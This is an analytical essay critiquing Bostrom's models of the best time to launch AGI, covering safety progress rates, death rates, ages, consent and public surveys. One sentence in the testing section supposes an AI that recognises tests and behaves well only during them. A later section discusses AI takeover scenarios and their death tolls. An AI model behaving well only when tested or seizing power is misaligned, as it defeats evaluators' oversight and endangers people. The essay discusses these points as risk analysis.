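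When developers can test the system, the best plan is a policy for whether to launch or keep working after each possible series of test results. Bostrom computed it numerically, working backward from the latest possible date. If AGI already exists and safety progress slows as in the table of pauses, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. Developers who follow the test-based policy instead wait an average of 1.4 years if the system's initial risk is really 1%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%.

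Tests can make the average launch earlier or later. In this scenario, they lengthen the average wait to about five years and lower the average P(doom) at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety work is faster in the third part of the pause, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise P(doom) from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers no longer hold back systems that are probably fairly safe. Testing makes living people better off in all eight scenarios, but only by 0.06% to 3.6%.

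The gains are small partly because the tests are weak. Leaving aside improvements between tests, a system with a 10% risk passes three in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 51% of the time. Three passes are poor evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 20%, though they would almost rule out a risk of 95%. The model also favors testing by assuming that each test is a fresh chance to catch a dangerous system, since a system that recognized tests and behaved well only during them might pass every time. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

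If safety work goes as expected, the recommended wait gets shorter each year. Someone who starts with a 50% risk and 9.4 years to wait will face a 45% risk a year later, with 8.4 years to wait. One reader worried that people who ran the model again after a year would get the same answer, so the wait would never end. An endless wait is more realistic if people give too much weight to whatever is about to happen. Like Bostrom's swimmer, who resolves to get into cold water but balks at the edge, decision-makers might approve of launching in general but say "not today" whenever the date arrived.

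### Longevity medicine without AGI

The best length of time to wait also depends on how many people die in the meantime. Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around the arrival of AGI, they would be more likely to rise than to fall. AI systems that fell just short of AGI might help people make bioweapons or provoke a major war, while new medicines would take years to get through trials and reach patients.

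A higher death rate shortens the best pause, though often not by much. If AGI already exists and the yearly risk of death doubles to 5%, the best pause is still 1.3 years when the starting risk is 50%. When the starting risk is 80%, it falls from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

A much lower death rate has a larger effect. At a 3% discount rate, if medicine cut the yearly risk of death to 0.07% before anyone launched AGI, the pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the starting risk were 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it were 80%. At a 1.5% discount rate, the pauses would be 15 and 34 years. Even people who no longer aged would want to launch eventually if they expected AGI to make life much better.

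Life-extension treatments could affect the best time to launch even before people have them. Bostrom imagines that we became confident that, within five years, medicine would slow aging by 90%. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, because people would be no more likely to die in that time than they now are in just under ten years.

A smaller advance would also change the best time to launch. Narrower AI and ordinary research might give the average living person 60 more years instead of 40. Under Bostrom's basic rule, with 10% safety progress, that lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 13%. The best wait then rises from eight months to four years if the starting risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to almost 13 if it is 50%.

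DaystarEld, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to live longer without AGI. Bostrom carefully considers different rates of safety progress, but in his main tables he treats that chance as almost zero. Bostrom replied in general terms and apologized for giving no numbers. He said that longevity medicine had progressed slowly so far, and that AI might speed it up before full superintelligence arrived, which was another reason to pause as late as possible.

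The objection is good, especially where the model gives a wait of months, because a medical advance could turn those months into years without stopping aging. But an unlikely advance should lengthen the wait less than one that people already expect.

### A death rate that is too high

A more basic problem is that Bostrom's timing models calculate the harm of waiting from a constant 2.5% annual risk of death. This rate gives the right average lifespan, but it is more than three times the actual death rate. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%.

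Nobody in the LessWrong discussion tested how much this changes the result. The first row of the next table is Bostrom's. The other rows are new calculations that use his basic rule with lower death rates, keeping safety progress at 10% a year.

| Yearly risk of death before AGI | Launch once P(doom) falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's figure) | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
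| 1.5% | 12% | 5 years | 14 years |
| 1.0% | 8% | 9 years | 17 years |
| 0.76% (today's actual rate) | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |

A constant annual death rate of 0.76% would be too low, because it implies that people have an average of 132 years left. The true rate will rise as the people now alive grow older, so the best wait lies between the first and last rows, probably closer to the last. The rule compares the safety gained by waiting a little longer with the deaths that would occur in that time, so the death rate around the launch date matters much more than the rate 40 years later. As a rough guess, people alive today who survive until the early 2040s will then be dying at about 1% a year. That would make the best wait about 17 years from a starting risk of 50%, and nine or ten years from 20%.

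Using the actual death rate makes less difference in Bostrom's refined models, where deaths are not the only reason to hurry. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after AGI, it lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to about 11 years if the initial risk is 50%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting more than two years.

People who count only the living should still accept some risk and launch eventually, well before AGI is perfectly safe. But with steady safety progress of 10% a year, the basic model supports waiting a decade or two rather than months, and launching at a P(doom) of 6% to 9% instead of 19%.

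### Inputs that nobody can measure

Actuaries can measure death rates, so anyone can correct that part of the model. The other inputs are much less certain.

If life after a successful launch is very long, its exact length has little effect on the best time to launch. With 10% safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, raising it from Bostrom's 1,400 years to a million shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. One reader, who complained that the 1,400 figure was arbitrary, had claimed that a million years would favor an immediate launch in almost every case. The length matters more when it is shorter. If people would have only 115 years left after a successful launch, as Dario Amodei's doubled lifespan implies, the best wait would be 13 years. If they would have 60 years left, it would be more than 19.

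Developers need to know both the initial P(doom) and when it has fallen far enough to launch. If a developer follows the rule and launches when they think P(doom) is 18%, but it is really 36%, they have launched more than six years too early.

The safety progress rate, the share of P(doom) that a year of work removes, is the hardest input to estimate because no one can measure P(doom). The rate also depends on how many people work on safety, how capable the systems they study are, and whether the remaining problems resemble those they have already solved. If each new generation of AI is more dangerous than the last, P(doom) could rise while safety research advances.

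The best time to launch depends heavily on the rate of safety progress. If the starting risk is 50%, Bostrom's basic rule favors launching immediately when progress is below about 2.3% a year. With progress of 10% a year, it favors waiting until P(doom) falls to 18.6%, and with 50% a year, until it falls to 3.4%. From this starting risk, the best wait is always less than ten years, but the acceptable risk at launch ranges from 50% to almost zero, so the model is a much better guide to how long to wait than to how much risk to accept.

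Not knowing how fast safety is improving is a reason to wait a little. Suppose P(doom) is 50% and safety progress is equally likely to be 1% or 50% a year. If it is 1%, waiting a year to find out shortens the average person's life expectancy by about ten years. If it is 50%, launching immediately instead of waiting four years reduces life expectancy by about 530 years. Even a small chance that safety work is going well justifies waiting, as long as people can tell within a year or so whether it is.

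The freedom to delay an irreversible decision, which economists call a real option, is most valuable when the outcome is very uncertain. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are nevertheless speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this by treating AGI as a race in which each side tries to move first. Bostrom's models have a single decision-maker, who can wait without losing the chance to launch, whereas a country or company that expects a rival to launch first cannot.

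## What the calculations leave out

Even with accurate death rates, a calculation like Bostrom's can lead to bad decisions because it counts only years of life, allows only two outcomes and assumes that someone can choose the launch date.

### Restate the risk as certain deaths

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that P(doom) can also stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die at launch. The LessWrong reader who had rerun his model objected that it then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider the plan monstrous, but both options give the average person 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now.

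Bostrom answered that he had not meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He also gave two reasons to treat the cases differently. Killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the numbers are equal. The lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, and some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

The reader replied that the timing models have the same problem. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, Bostrom's basic rule is to launch when P(doom) falls to 32%. The matching lottery would kill 32% of people, or 2.6 billion. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the gamble worse than the lottery, because the lottery's survivors could rebuild. Even 3% of today's population is 246 million people, roughly as many as were alive 2,000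 years ago.

Fairness therefore favors the gamble, in which people live or die together and nobody gains centuries of life because others die. The lottery is unfair because billions die for the benefit of others, but humanity continues. The gamble is worse overall only if losing everyone matters more than that unfairness.

Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, since developers who launch a system with a known 32% risk are themselves exposing people to that risk. Suppose a treatment gave most people 1,400 years of life but killed a random 32%. Most of us would be horrified if someone put it in the water supply, even though no one intended the deaths. But some people might choose to take it. We are horrified largely because someone would be imposing it without consent, so the objection is stronger against imposing the risk than against accepting it.

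### Count wishes that are not about years of life

Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom has a very narrow idea of what is good for people, since a total of life-years leaves out other things they want, such as happy children and a world they can understand.

Bostrom writes that an old person who would gain from an early launch might prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but a young person might want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so he expects such wishes roughly to cancel out. They would cancel out if everyone had the same number of people who cared about them equally, because counting that care would add the same weight to everyone's interests. But many parents would put a child's life before their own, and fewer adults would do that for an aging parent, so family feeling probably favors waiting somewhat longer. Life-years also leave out grief, which is a reason to hurry because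 ordinary deaths leave people in mourning.

On whether people would still understand their world, Bostrom replied that AI could explain things better and perhaps improve our minds. He added that most people already use devices they don't understand, and that even experts have no theory of quantum gravity. That is true, but a phone's owner can assume that some engineer understands it. People may want humans to keep understanding and running the world, even if they personally could not.

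One can include such wishes by giving life after AGI a lower quality. Suppose a year in a strange, machine-run world is worth half a year now. If AGI gave people 1,400 years instead of 40, this discount would lower the break-even risk only from 97% to 94%, because those years would still be worth 700 of today's. If AGI gave them 60 years, those would be worth only 30 of today's, and no risk would be worth taking.

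Another participant doubted that most people want extreme longevity, since societies give it no priority. For someone who doesn't value the extra years, only a better life can justify any risk. If life after AGI were twice as good but the same length, the break-even risk would be 50%.

Haggstrom thinks people's real preferences are even further from the model. He predicts that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to override such responses on the ground that people are confused about their own interests.

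This is a prediction, not a survey result, and a first reaction to a bizarre question may not last. People's answers about extinction changed a great deal when Schubert's team described the future differently. But a calculation in life-years cannot show that someone who still refuses after careful thought is making a mistake. Bostrom partly agrees, since he compares his analysis to advice for a surgical patient, who makes the final decision.

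### Add outcomes other than long life and death

In Bostrom's models, a launch gives people either a long life or immediate death. The models leave out permanent servitude, which one LessWrong participant feared. Another replied that rulers would have no economic reason to keep servants once machines did every job better. This second participant also imagined a ruler who gave everyone eternal life in luxury but brainwashed them into gratitude, and preferred even that to a world with death and suffering. The first participant answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant, and that this desire has often turned ugly.

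Nobody knows how such rulers would behave. But medicine that let people live for centuries would also let a ruler keep them alive that long, so longer lives make the worst outcomes worse as well as improving the best ones.

Suppose a launch has a probability s of leading to a life worse than death that lasts as long as the good life would have. Let k be how bad each of those years is compared with how good a year is now, and L the number of years people live after a launch that doesn't kill them. Launching then raises the average value of people's lives only if

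P(doom) < 1 − 40/L − s × (1 + k)

The table gives the break-even risk for k = 1, where a bad year is as bad as a year now is good, and for k = 10.

| Chance of the bad outcome (s) | 1,400 years, k = 1 | 1,400 years, k = 10 | 60 years, k = 1 | 60 years, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 33% | 33% |
| 1% | 95% | 86% | 31% | 22% |
| 5% | 87% | 42% | 23% | Never launch |
| 10% | 77% | Never launch | 13% | Never launch |

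If k is 10, each percentage point of s lowers the break-even risk by 11 points. A modest chance of a very bad outcome can therefore matter more than any choice of discount rate. There is no agreed way to measure k, and k would be limited if people were free to end their lives. Some of the danger exists even without a launch, since a dictator might use weaker AI to entrench himself.

Safety research may not reduce this danger. A method that makes AI do exactly what its owner wants lowers P(doom) but might help a tyrant. If such a method lowered P(doom) by ten percentage points and raised s by one, with k at 10, people would be slightly worse off on average.

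A successful launch might also leave most people's lifespans unchanged. One participant suggested that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires might live 1,400 years. If everyone else kept their usual 40, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours.

A correction in the other direction is that an AI that seized power might not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. An AI in full control might destroy the human habitat as it built more industry, but he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a slight preference for sparing people might therefore save most of them, unless killing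 them helped the AI win or keep power.

John Clark Levin thinks a takeover would be much deadlier, killing about 89% of people on average. He expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction, because people would fight back and, if they lost, hospitals, power grids and armies would fail together. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes. About half of them kill everyone aboard, and few kill around half the people aboard. If the chance of takeover were 20%, an average of 10% of people would die by Greenblatt's figure and 18% by Levin's. Both figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes very speculative.

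The break-even risk again depends on what happens to the survivors. Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity. If the survivors had 1,400 good years, launching would raise average life expectancy even if a takeover were certain. If they lived out their usual 40 years, the break-even chance of takeover would be nearly 99%. But if the AI kept them alive for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as life now is good, the break-even chance would be 65%. Greenblatt expects survivors to lose all power and says some might face outcomes worse than death. Lower death estimates therefore don't necessarily strengthen the argument for launching.

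### Ask who controls the date

The timing models calculate the best launch date as if someone could choose it. Bostrom warns that nobody has such control, and that attempts to change the date could have side effects larger than the change itself. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the models in favor of acceleration anyway, and Bostrom admitted this was plausible.

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The table condenses them into four groups and adds a matching danger of haste to each, since his list covers only pauses.

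| What goes wrong | When people try to pause | When people hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Others respond badly | Work moves to secret programs, armies or less careful countries | Rivals hurry too, and cut safety work |
| The result is permanent | A short pause becomes a lasting ban, or its enforcement leads to tyranny | Nobody can recall a released system, and its owner may keep power |
| Danger builds up | Chips and algorithms improve, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends | Powerful systems spread before anyone has learned to control them |
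| The public reacts | False alarms discredit those who warned, or activists turn violent | A serious accident leads to the lasting ban that Bostrom fears |

A supporter of a pause objected that many of Bostrom's examples are pauses that fail. A successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would last until there was wide agreement on safety. The supporter added that the world already controls nuclear material without a global tyranny, and that large data centers are no harder to control. This objection assumes that a pause would succeed, which nobody can guarantee, so it doesn't resolve Bostrom's problem. But a failed pause should be compared with what would have happened without it. For example, most foreign developers who carry on during a pause would have been working anyway.

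The danger also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading company uses up its lead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. With leads of only a few months, it would be short. A government ban could last longer but might exempt the military. A worldwide ban with inspections could remove that exemption, but if it lasted too long, development could not continue anywhere. He also suggests a more limited deal in which the United States and China stop large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

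A ban might last because the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait, and each new group has its own reasons for delay. A later government could lift it, whereas nobody could undo a launch that killed everyone. But for people alive today, a 60-year ban would be almost as final as a permanent one. On a person-affecting view, being able to lift the ban later is valuable mainly if a government does so within a few decades.

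Racing can make even careful governments reckless. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives a formula for when to launch AGI. With safety progress of 10% a year, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction launches when P(doom) falls to 9%. If it also sees a 10% yearly chance that a rival will launch first, and considers that as bad as its own destruction, it launches at a P(doom) of 52%. If the rival reasons the same way, each side's haste gives the other a reason to accept more risk.

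Whether to attempt a pause depends on how much good it would do if it worked and how much harm if it failed. If P(doom) starts at 50% and safety progress is 10% a year, the ideal wait in Bostrom's basic model adds about 210 years to average life expectancy. A botched attempt that led to an immediate launch with P(doom) five percentage points higher would reduce average life expectancy by about 70 years. The attempt would then be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-four chance of success.

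With a starting risk of 20%, Bostrom's ideal wait adds less than one year, so even a small chance of such a failure would outweigh the gain. But at the more realistic death rate of 1% a year, the ideal wait would add about 70 years, and the attempt would need only about an even chance of success to be worthwhile.

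## Age, health and who decides

Bostrom's timing models use the same 2.5% yearly risk of death for everyone. Americans reach that risk at about 73. At 40 the risk is roughly a tenth as high, and for a gravely ill person it may be 20 times higher. DaystarEld, the LessWrong commenter, complained that Bostrom was confusing the interests of everyone alive with those of a person over 60 who might have cancer. Bostrom says that the best date differs from person to person, but he doesn't calculate by how much.

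### The launch rule at different ages

Bostrom's basic rule applies to individuals as well as populations. A person should want the launch once P(doom) falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), where m₀ is their own risk of dying this year.

The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives the probability of death at every age in 2023. The table below is a new calculation, not one of Bostrom's. It averages the risks of men and women and keeps his 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, with a safety progress rate of 10%. The waits count only years of life.

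| Age | Yearly risk of death | Launch once P(doom) falls to (years of life only) | Launch once P(doom) falls to (3% discount rate, life twice as good) | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08% | 0.1% | 11% | 23 years | 28 years |
| 40 | 0.24% | 2% | 12% | 14 years | 19 years |
| 50 | 0.41% | 3% | 13% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 60 | 0.91% | 7% | 16% | 6 years | 11 years |
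| 70 | 1.9% | 15% | 22% | 2 years | 7 years |
| 80 | 4.8% | 32% | 35% | None | 3 years |
| 90 | 14% | 59% | 59% | None | None |

Each threshold applies at the age shown. A 40-year-old who faces a 20% risk today would wait 14 years. They would not wait for the risk to fall to 2%, because at 54 they would accept more than 4%. An American woman of 20 has a yearly risk of death of only 0.044%, which is below the 0.07% that Bostrom assumes after AGI, so she has no reason to hurry if she counts only years of life.

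In Bostrom's model, if the only alternative were never to build AGI, even the average 20-year-old would accept up to a 96% risk of being killed by it, since they have 59 years left and could have 1,400 if it went well. So in the model, young and old agree that AGI should be launched eventually, but disagree about when.

A lag between AGI and the cures makes everyone more impatient. If the treatments arrived ten years after AGI, the people who missed them because AGI was delayed would be those who died ten years from now. A 40-year-old should then accept a risk of roughly 3% and an 80-year-old roughly 59%, the figures the table gives for people ten years older.

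### Impatience for a better life

Discounting the future at 3% and assuming that life after AGI is twice as good together raise the 40-year-old's threshold from 2% to 12%. With only the better life, the threshold stays at about 2%, and with only the discount rate, it falls to about 1%.

They matter together because a discount rate reduces the value of the future enough for a year's delay to matter. For this 40-year-old, a successful launch is worth about 65 of today's years. Delaying it by a year loses two of those years and adds one ordinary year. Without discounting, the launch is worth 2,800 of today's years, and a one-year delay hardly matters unless the person dies during it.

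The danger of dying before AGI accounts for little of the 40-year-old's 12% threshold, which would still be 11% if they were already as safe as people would be after AGI. So for people up to about 60, wanting a better life sooner is a stronger reason to hurry than the danger of dying first. At 80, the danger of dying is the stronger reason, since the two changes raise the threshold only from 32% to 35%.

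This weakens the comparison with surgery for most living people. A heart patient hurries because the disease may kill them next month. A healthy 40-year-old who would accept a 12% risk of death to get AGI is more like someone who has a dangerous operation because they are tired of waiting for a better life.

### AI executives and the gravely ill

The next table, also newly calculated, applies the same rules to particular people, using the average death rate for American men of their age in December 2026.

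| Person | Age | Threshold, years of life only | Threshold, 3% discount rate and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 41 | 2% | 13% |
| Dario Amodei | 43 | 3% | 13% |
| Demis Hassabis | 50 | 4% | 14% |
| Elon Musk | 55 | 6% | 16% |
| Ray Kurzweil | 78 | 30% | 34% |
| Someone with an even chance of dying within a year | Any | 87% | 85% |

The heads of the leading labs are near the cautious end of this scale. If Altman cared only about how long he lived and thought P(doom) was 20%, he should want to wait 12 or 13 years. Their real thresholds are probably lower, because rich people live longer. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1% of American men live almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%. If Hassabis had half the average risk for his age, his threshold would fall from 4% to under 2%. Leaders may or may not act on these interests.

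Gravely ill people have by far the most to gain from accelerating AGI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute even this in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book. They argue that sick and dying people very likely have a better chance of survival if humanity holds back, because superintelligence would kill them too, while ordinary medical research could continue without it. Their conclusion follows if doom is almost certain, as they believe. If P(doom) is below about 87%, the person in the table does better with a launch now than after a short wait, unless ordinary research is about to cure their disease.

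But the launch must also produce a cure quickly. If it took five years, only 3% of people this ill would live to receive it, and their threshold would fall slightly, to 84%. If it took ten years, only 0.1% would live to receive it, and the threshold would fall to 42%. Amodei allows five to ten years for a century of medical progress, so many of the people whom others cite as a reason for speed would die before it helped them.

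### Wealth and access

Bostrom argues that people whose lives are hard now can reasonably accept more risk, because they would lose less and gain more. At a 3% discount rate, a 40-year-old whose life AGI would make four times as good could accept a risk of up to 18%. For someone of the same age who is already so comfortable that AGI would lengthen their life but not improve it, the limit is about 1%.

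Wealth also affects how well people age. According to CNY55, 61% of older Americans with high incomes said in a 2025 Pew survey that they were aging very well, compared with 39% of those with lower incomes. Poorer people thus have more to gain from medicine that restores health.

The claim that poor people should want AGI sooner assumes that the benefits reach them. If the alternative is never launching AGI, a 40-year-old who is sure of treatment should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 97%. With only a 1% chance of treatment, the figure is about 25%. For someone who would get neither treatment nor any other improvement in their life, it is zero, because they would share the danger for no benefit. Bostrom's paper does not address most questions about who would benefit.

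### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom thinks it supports an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from it, and the old and sick may not live to see a later, safer launch. He considers the objection that people in poor countries tend to be young and so have time to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, because people in poor countries are younger, but it does not disappear.

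The effect of giving priority to the worse off depends on who counts as worse off. In a population where half the people are 40 and half are 80, a planner who counts everyone's years equally should launch AGI at a P(doom) of up to 19%. That threshold rises to 26% if each 80-year-old counts three times as much as a 40-year-old, and falls to 11% if the extra weight goes to the 40-year-olds instead.

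The old could be considered worse off because they have fewer years left, or the young because they have lived fewer. Bostrom rejects the view that having lived fewer years gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30. A single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim to the medicine merely for having lived less.

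He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. He suggests that in rich countries, people aged about 80 can expect the shortest total lives, because children will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. This comparison would give extra weight to most old people and so favor developing AGI faster.

The American life table only partly supports this. Suppose medicine keeps pushing back everyone's expected date of death by 0.2 years per calendar year. Newborns could then expect to live to about 98, people now 40 to about 91, people now 60 to about 89, and people now 80 to between 91 and 92. People around 60 would have the shortest expected lives, but the differences among adults over 40 are too small to justify giving any age group much extra weight. If medical progress stopped, newborns would have the shortest expected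 lives, at 78, and the argument would favor caution.

A prioritarian could also ask who would be worst off after a launch, rather than without one. If the launch killed everyone, a five-year-old would have had 75 fewer years of life than an 80-year-old. Someone who gives priority to the people with the worst lives overall should be especially anxious to avoid that outcome. Bostrom's case for speed is stronger if we judge people's prospects in advance than if we judge how their lives turn out.

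Affection between old and young can bring their preferences closer together. If an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old grandchild each care about the other's years as much as their own, both should want to launch at about 19%, instead of 32% for the grandparent and 0.1% for the grandchild. With two grandchildren, the shared figure falls to 13%. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to old people's interests would also give some weight to the interests of the younger people they love, which slightly favors waiting. He also considers friendship but sees no clear effect, since the very old have lost many friends and the very young have not yet made many.

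### A full life at seventy

Bostrom also discusses the "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. Adopting this view would change his results more than any choice of prioritarian weights. In the American table, a 40-year-old can already expect to live 28 of the 30 years before 70. A successful AGI would raise that to nearly 30. If later years had no value and life got no better, the highest risk worth taking for the 40-year-old, even compared with never launching, would be about 6% instead of 97%, and an 80-year-old would have nothing to gain or lose.

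The full cup view makes a stronger claim than the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to patients who have not yet had a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, fair innings would presumably mean 500 years, but 70 would still be enough on the full cup view.

Bostrom replies that people confuse old age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and the loss of friends. If medicine restored an 80-year-old's health, and their friends could expect to live on too, he sees no reason why more life should stop being good for that person. He cites a 1998 study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. The researchers asked patients how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health, and more than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on their behalf had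 expected them to give up more. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

These answers are good evidence against stopping the count at 70. But they show only that people of 80 want another year, and no such evidence exists for healthy people of 800. One can reject the full cup view and still think that the tenth century of a life is worth less than the first.

### How long people want to live

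Few Americans say they want the lifespans that Bostrom assumes. Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they’re 91* (2025) reports a September 2025 survey that asked 8,750 US adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" Men gave an average of 93 and women 88. Respondents could enter any age up to 200, but only 5% chose 121 or older (Pew Research Center, 2025, detailed results). A quarter chose 80 or younger.

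Views seem to have changed little since 2013. The median ideal lifespan was 90 in both 2013 and 2025. In a 2013 Pew survey, 56% of Americans said they would not want treatments that would let people live to 120, according to BenefitsPRO (2013).

The 2025 answers make a large difference if we take them literally. The average American of 40 has about 41 years left and would need 51 to reach 91. If years after 91 had no value, the highest risk worth taking to reach that age, compared with never launching, would be about 20%.

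But the question included nothing about health. Someone who imagines being frail at 120 may well prefer to stop at 90, but might answer differently if they could have the body of a 25-year-old. People may also change their minds as the date approaches, as Tsevat's patients suggest. The survey is better evidence that people currently have no strong wish to live for centuries than that they would refuse to do so in good health.

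### What risks people accept

No representative poll appears to have asked what chance of extinction people would accept in exchange for much longer lives. Pollsters usually ask how likely or worrying people find extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026. In that survey, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

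The headline is unfair to these voters. Someone can care about extinction and still rank prices or health care higher, perhaps because they doubt that politicians can do anything about AI. Many people may give a high estimate without quite believing it, so the answers do not show that a quarter of voters accept the danger.

Younger people seem more worried about extinction. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 62% of American adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29% of those 65 or older. That fits the calculation by age, since the young have more years to lose, but the question covered every cause of extinction, not only AI.

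The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast development to continue without regulation. The institute wrote the questions, so their wording may favor its position, but the margin is wide. "Proven safe" is also a much stricter standard than Bostrom's.

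Surveys of experts have not covered what risk is acceptable either. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs, and 170 replied. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be extremely good and an 18% chance of an existential catastrophe. Participants in AGI conferences put the chance of catastrophe at 24%, while the most-cited AI researchers put it at 8%. The conference participants had chosen to attend meetings on the subject, two of which Müller and Bostrom had organized.

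The 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5%, has similar problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. Selection may also work in the other direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be the ones who read them.

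AI leaders estimate the risk of catastrophe more often than they say how much risk they would accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and that Musk has put it as high as 20%. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include many outcomes short of extinction. None of the three has said he would accept the risk he estimated.

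Musk came closest at a conference in March 2024, when he agreed with Hinton's range and said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. But on the figures above, a 55-year-old man who puts P(doom) at 20% should still wait about two years if he is impatient for a better life, and about six if he cares only about living longer.

In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He put his own at 2%. He argued that humanity faces many other dangers and that AI might save us from them.

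In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Haggstrom does not give his own figure for this limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, so a limit is meaningful only if it covers the whole course of development.

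### Consent

Haggstrom imagines a taxi driver who is about to cross a canal when the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. As in Russian roulette, the passengers were safe beforehand. The driver at least asks them, whereas the heads of AI companies have asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

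Informed consent in medicine lets each patient refuse. Haggstrom accepts that this cannot work for a technology that affects everyone, because one person's refusal would stop it, and such a rule would have blocked most technological progress. Under any weaker rule, some people must bear a risk they rejected. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters understand them. In August 2025 he wrote that none of this existed.

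Very few voters in Jain's mid-2026 survey ranked AI among their main concerns. It is also hard to tell how well people understand the danger. The Existential Risk Observatory asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts them as aware if they mention AI unprompted. This is a useful test of whether people have heard of the risk, but it doesn't measure whether they know how large the risk is or what they might gain by taking it.

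In his essay on Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom says that leaving out consent suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Jan Kulveit by saying that one can work out how different choices would serve various interests without deciding which person or institution ought to choose. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks the main question may be how people with some influence should try to nudge it.

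Bostrom is right that a cost-benefit analysis does not settle who decides, and voters would need something like his calculations. But his reply does not entitle a developer to act on the results.

Putting the launch to a vote would probably also change its date. If voters cared only about their own years of life and half of them were under 50, a launch would win a majority once P(doom) fell to about 3%. A planner who added up everyone's life-years would launch earlier, at 6% to 9% with realistic death rates, because old people's high death rates raise the average. If voters also discounted the future at 3% and expected life to become twice as good, the majority would accept a P(doom) of about 13%.

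A vote would still leave some people bound by a choice they reject. Children, who have the most years ahead of them, could not take part. Dying people could vote, but the healthy would outvote them. Haggstrom's rule also requires consent for a launch but not for a delay. A failed launch kills everyone, which is a good reason to demand more agreement for it, but someone with a year to live could fairly object that they never consented to the delay.

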